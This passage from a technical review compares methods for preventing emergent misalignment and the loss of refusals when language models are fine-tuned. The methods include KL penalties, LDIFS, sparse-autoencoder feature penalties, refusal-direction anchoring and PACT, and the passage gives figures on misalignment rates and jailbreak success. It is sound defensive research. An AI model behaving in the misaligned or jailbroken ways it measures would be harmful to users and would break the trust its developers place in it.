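Of the last two defences, the persona-vector defence adds a direction associated with evil answers to the hidden states during training. This reduces the training pressure to change the weights to produce that direction, and developers leave it out when they use the model. The other mixes 5 percent harmless examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models predict their answers much worse than the aligned model does.

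Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between LDIFS and KL is large on all four datasets. Kaczér and colleagues repeated most of the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. In that model, the KL penalty lowered misalignment on the legal data from 40.8 to 5.8 percent. They reported no LDIFS run at that size.

### The cost of the KL penalty

A defence should also let the model learn its new task. To check this, Kaczér and colleagues measured how often the model gave harmful answers on the topic it was trained on, and also ran tests with harmless data. In one test, they redefined the arithmetic operators, for example by swapping plus and times. In another, the model answered questions about texts in Faroese, a language it had probably seen little of.

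| What the model learned | Before training | No defence | LDIFS | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful legal answers | 0.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| Insecure code | 3.0 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 48.2 |
| Arithmetic with plus and times swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| Questions in Faroese | 0.0 | 41.6 | 39.5 | 44.6 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators, but it learned to answer Faroese questions at least as well as without a defence. Kaczér and colleagues therefore leave open how much the penalty would hinder realistic tasks. The persona vector did not hinder learning on either task. But when they trained a smaller model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 66 to 38 percent with a strong persona vector, while it rose to 91 percent without a defence and to 88 percent with a KL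 penalty.

The zero on swapped arithmetic is surprising for a KL weight of only 0.1. Suppose both the training loss and the penalty are averages over tokens, and the penalty is the divergence from the reference to the trained model. For a token whose correct value is $y$, the output distribution that minimises the total loss is

$$p(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[x = y] + \lambda\, p_{\theta_0}(x)}{1 + \lambda}$$

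where $\mathbf{1}[x = y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the correct token gets a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 91 percent, however unlikely the reference thought it was. A penalty this weak shouldn't stop a model from learning swapped operators, although it might slow the learning down. The actual penalty may have been much stronger than its weight suggests, for example if the code added it up over tokens while averaging the training loss. Nobody has tested this explanation.

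### Why LDIFS changed so little

LDIFS affected neither misalignment nor learning at any of the five weights that Kaczér and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 1.0. On the legal data, misalignment stayed between 25.3 and 26.9 percent, with no trend. With the KL penalty, misalignment fell from 23.5 percent to almost zero over the same range of weights.

The simplest explanation is that the LDIFS penalty was too weak to hold the hidden states in place, but this remains untested because Kaczér and colleagues didn't report how far the hidden states moved with or without it. The penalty's strength depends heavily on how the code scales the distance. The published formula sums the squared changes over all tokens and anchored layers. For a text of 100 tokens, five layers of 3,584 numbers each give about 1.8 million entries. If every entry moved by 0.1, the sum would be about 18,000, which would far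 outweigh a training loss of around 1 even at the smallest weight. The average would be only 0.01, which would hardly matter even at the largest weight. The results look more consistent with an average, or a distance between normalised vectors, than with a sum. Mukhoti and colleagues, who normalised the hidden states, used a weight of 10 for their image models, ten times the largest weight in this test.

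Two other explanations are possible but also untested. The model may have learned the harmful behaviour above the last anchored layer, since the anchoring could leave the last three of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers unconstrained. Or the harmful change may have been only a small part of the total movement in the hidden states. A penalty that treats every direction equally would then have to restrict the whole task to stop it.

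The choice of text alone doesn't explain the result, because the KL penalty worked with the same fine-tuning examples. A fair comparison of the two penalties would raise the LDIFS weight until it slowed learning as much as the KL penalty did, and then measure misalignment under each.

### Penalising twenty features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, showed that a penalty on hidden states can prevent most emergent misalignment if it targets the right features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,900 examples of bad advice or insecure code. For the penalty, they used a sparse autoencoder that turns the hidden state after layer 20 into about 131,000 features. They chose 20 of these in three steps:

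1. Compare the original model with one that has become misaligned, and list the features whose average activity rose or fell most.
2. Push the original model's hidden states along each feature's direction to see whether this causes misaligned answers, and push the misaligned model's the opposite way to see whether this removes them.
3. Repeat the test at different strengths, and keep the features with the largest effect that doesn't make the answers incoherent.

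The penalty only counts movement in the harmful direction. With $z_k$ for the value of feature $k$ in the trained model and $z_k^0$ for its value in the original, it is

$$L_{\text{block}} = \sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2$$

averaged over the answer tokens. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ has a value of 2 in the original model, a rise to 3 costs 1 and a fall to 0 costs nothing.

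After training on bad financial advice, 40 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Penalizing 20 features with a weight of 1,000 lowered this to 21 percent. A weight of 100,000 lowered it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features with a weight of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 percent on average across six training topics. The model learned the narrow task only about 4 percent less well, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

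Like LDIFS, this penalty compared the models only on the fine-tuning examples. It succeeded with far larger penalty weights, applied to one layer and a few features. The choice of features mattered, since 20 random ones gave no protection and the 20 whose activity changed most gave only partial protection. The experiment used a different model and different fine-tuning topics from Kaczér and colleagues' and had no LDIFS run, so it doesn't show which difference matters most. It also tested KL penalties of several strengths, which gave less protection for the same loss of task performance.

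A narrow penalty can also become less effective as training continues. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even when the penalty had a high weight. Freezing the layers above layer 20 had helped in the single-pass runs but did not prevent this return. Replacing the hidden states at layer 20 with the original model's removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present there. They searched again and found other features at the same layer that could cause misaligned answers, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower.

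A penalty on the full hidden state at layer 20 would have covered the new features without a search for them, but it would also have penalized changes that the task needed. Developers could combine a strong penalty on known harmful features with a weaker one on everything else, though this experiment didn't test that.

A developer who knows which features are most responsible for misalignment can also monitor them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that these features became less active when a misaligned model was retrained on correct data.

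### Holding the refusal direction in place

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) calculated a single refusal direction at each layer by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a hidden state makes a model refuse, while removing it makes the model comply.

When they recalculated the direction during ordinary fine-tuning, they found that it turned steadily away from its original position, most sharply in the first pass through the data. They therefore penalised changes in each hidden state's position along the original direction $\hat r^{\ell}$:

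$$\sum_{\ell} \sum_i \left| \hat r^{\ell} \cdot \big(h_i^{\ell}(\theta) - h_i^{\ell}(\theta_0)\big) \right|$$

The sum covers all layers and answer tokens in the training examples. It penalizes only the component of a hidden-state change along $\hat r^{\ell}$. Because the distance isn't squared, the pull against small changes is as strong as the pull against large ones.

The training data combined reasoning problems with general instructions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after training. The attacks included plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

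| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| No penalty | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Moderate penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Moderate penalty, plus safety examples | 17.0 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Strong early penalty, plus safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

The penalties had almost no effect on reasoning. Llama 2's reasoning score rose from 41.6 to 66.0 percent without a penalty, and to between 66.2 and 67.0 percent with one. The refusal direction also rotated less with a penalty than without one, although the penalty applied only to ordinary training examples.

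The protection varied a lot between models. For Llama 3, the moderate penalty helped little until Du and colleagues added 1,000 safety examples. Those examples teach safe behaviour directly, so they would help even without a penalty. On Llama 2, the examples alone lowered the attack success rate to 35.3 percent, and combining them with the moderate penalty lowered it to 17.0 percent.

A strong penalty throughout training was safer than a moderate one but hindered the task. Applying the strong penalty only at the start avoided this problem but made training longer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found the same advantage for an early penalty on outputs. A KL penalty during only the first of three passes limited unwanted traits with less loss of task performance than a constant penalty, while one that started late did worse than a constant penalty.

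Misalignment came back in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs even though they applied their penalty throughout. A penalty applied only early in training may therefore not be enough when developers train a model for a long time.

### Anchoring a few words of the output

Output anchors can be selective too. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* introduces PACT, which applies a KL penalty only to about 50 tokens that matter for refusals. To choose them, the researchers ran an aligned Qwen2.5-7B and its pre-alignment version on harmful questions paired with the aligned model's answers, then picked the tokens whose probability alignment had raised most. These include "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide".

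In the unaligned model, making these tokens more likely lowered the attack success rate from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, and blocking them raised it to 41.5 percent. Changing random tokens made almost no difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned model to sort news stories by topic, with harmful examples making up 10 percent of the training data. Without a defence, the attack success rate on HarmBench reached 95.0 percent. The table shows the results as they added each part of PACT in turn.

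| Penalty | Attacks that succeeded | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL on all tokens | 73.0 | 89.3 |
| KL on the 50 safety tokens only | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| More weight on the most important tokens | 51.5 | 89.2 |
| Reference partly based on the answer alone | 10.5 | 88.7 |
| That correction fades later in the answer | 13.5 | 89.1 |

Limiting the penalty to 50 tokens helped only slightly. The largest gain came from changing the reference model's input. In an ordinary output anchor, the reference predicts each token from the harmful question and the harmful answer so far. An answer that already complies can make the reference less likely to refuse, and the anchor then holds the trained model to less safe predictions. PACT also runs the reference without the question and gives that prediction more weight when the trained model seems uncertain how to refuse.

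Hidden-state anchors may have the same problem. When LDIFS compares two models on harmful legal advice, its targets are the hidden states the reference produces while processing that advice. These may differ from the states that determine whether the reference would give such advice. The KL penalty in the same experiment prevented most misalignment without PACT's correction, so an anchor can work despite this problem.

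Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, used an even smaller set of words, penalising squared changes in the logits of "I", "cannot" or both at every position in the training text. After fine-tuning on 100 very harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful responses 62.3 percent of the time without the penalty and never with it. Llama 3's rate fell from 47.3 percent to between 4.0 and 13.5 percent, depending on which words the penalty covered.

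The penalty also helped when the fine-tuning data was harmless. With a LoRA adapter of rank 32, fine-tuning on general instructions raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses to 31.7 percent, and penalising changes in "I" kept the rate at zero. On commonsense reasoning, the penalty raised accuracy from 50.8 to 67.5 percent with an adapter of the same size, but with a smaller adapter the two results differed by only one point. The larger adapter made training without the penalty unstable, which probably explains most of the accuracy gain.

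Bach and Tran used a stronger penalty for data they considered risky than for harmless data, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not know which kind it has. They also acknowledge that refusal words cover only part of alignment. Emergent misalignment can appear in answers that call for no refusal, and neither study of selected tokens tested for it, so the low attack rates in those studies are not evidence that these anchors would prevent it.

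### Choosing the anchor texts

The penalties so far used the fine-tuning data, which is convenient but puts the anchor in direct conflict with the new task. Some methods for removing dangerous knowledge or behaviour avoid this by comparing hidden states on separate texts. With $C$ for the texts on which the model should change and $R$ for those on which it should stay the same, their loss has the form

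$$L = L_{\text{change}}(C) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} \left\| H_{\theta}(x) - H_{\theta_0}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge, and representation rerouting both use a loss with two parts. In RMU, the first part pushes the hidden states for hazardous texts towards a random direction. In representation rerouting, it pushes the hidden states for harmful requests away from their original values. The second part, the retain term, is an ordinary hidden-state anchor that protects general abilities on harmless text.

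Fine-tuning an aligned model should change how it processes the new task's text but preserve its hidden states on harmful requests. Peng and colleagues built a defence that runs a batch of harmful requests through the model at each training step and penalises squared changes in features that a sparse autoencoder has linked to refusal. It also restricts weight updates to directions that barely affect how the feed-forward layers process a set of harmful requests.

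Averaged over three harmless fine-tuning tasks, the method lowered the share of harmful responses from 52.5 to 10.8 percent for Llama 2 7B and from 64.5 to 24.2 percent for Mistral 7B. Llama 2's task accuracy stayed at about 85 percent. Protection weakened as the share of harmful training examples grew. With 5 percent harmful data, Llama 2 gave harmful responses 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent without a defence. With 50 percent harmful data, the figures were 30.8 and 82.0 percent.

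Each half of the method alone did better than most of the other defences in the comparison, and the two together did best. The hidden-state half's success is encouraging for anchoring, but that half uses different texts and features from LDIFS, and Peng and colleagues didn't test a penalty on full hidden states with the same harmful requests. The tests also relied mainly on direct harmful requests, much like the ones used in the penalty.

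Emergent misalignment shows up in answers to ordinary questions, so developers may need anchor texts of that kind too. The way Kaczér and colleagues chose safe training examples suggests how to find them. They scored each example by how much worse several misaligned models predicted its answer than the aligned model did:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

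Here each $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers that the aligned model predicts almost perfectly from dominating the ranking. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset being tested.

Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals. Kaczér and colleagues removed these because they made the model less coherent on general questions. The remaining examples reduced misalignment to an average of 1.0 percent over the four datasets, compared with 2.2 percent for the same number of random examples. They also led to fewer incoherent answers, 13.4 percent compared with 18.5 percent. Developers could use the same score to choose texts for a hidden-state anchor. Those texts would be useful if the hidden states of aligned and misaligned models also differ most on them, which developers could check before training.
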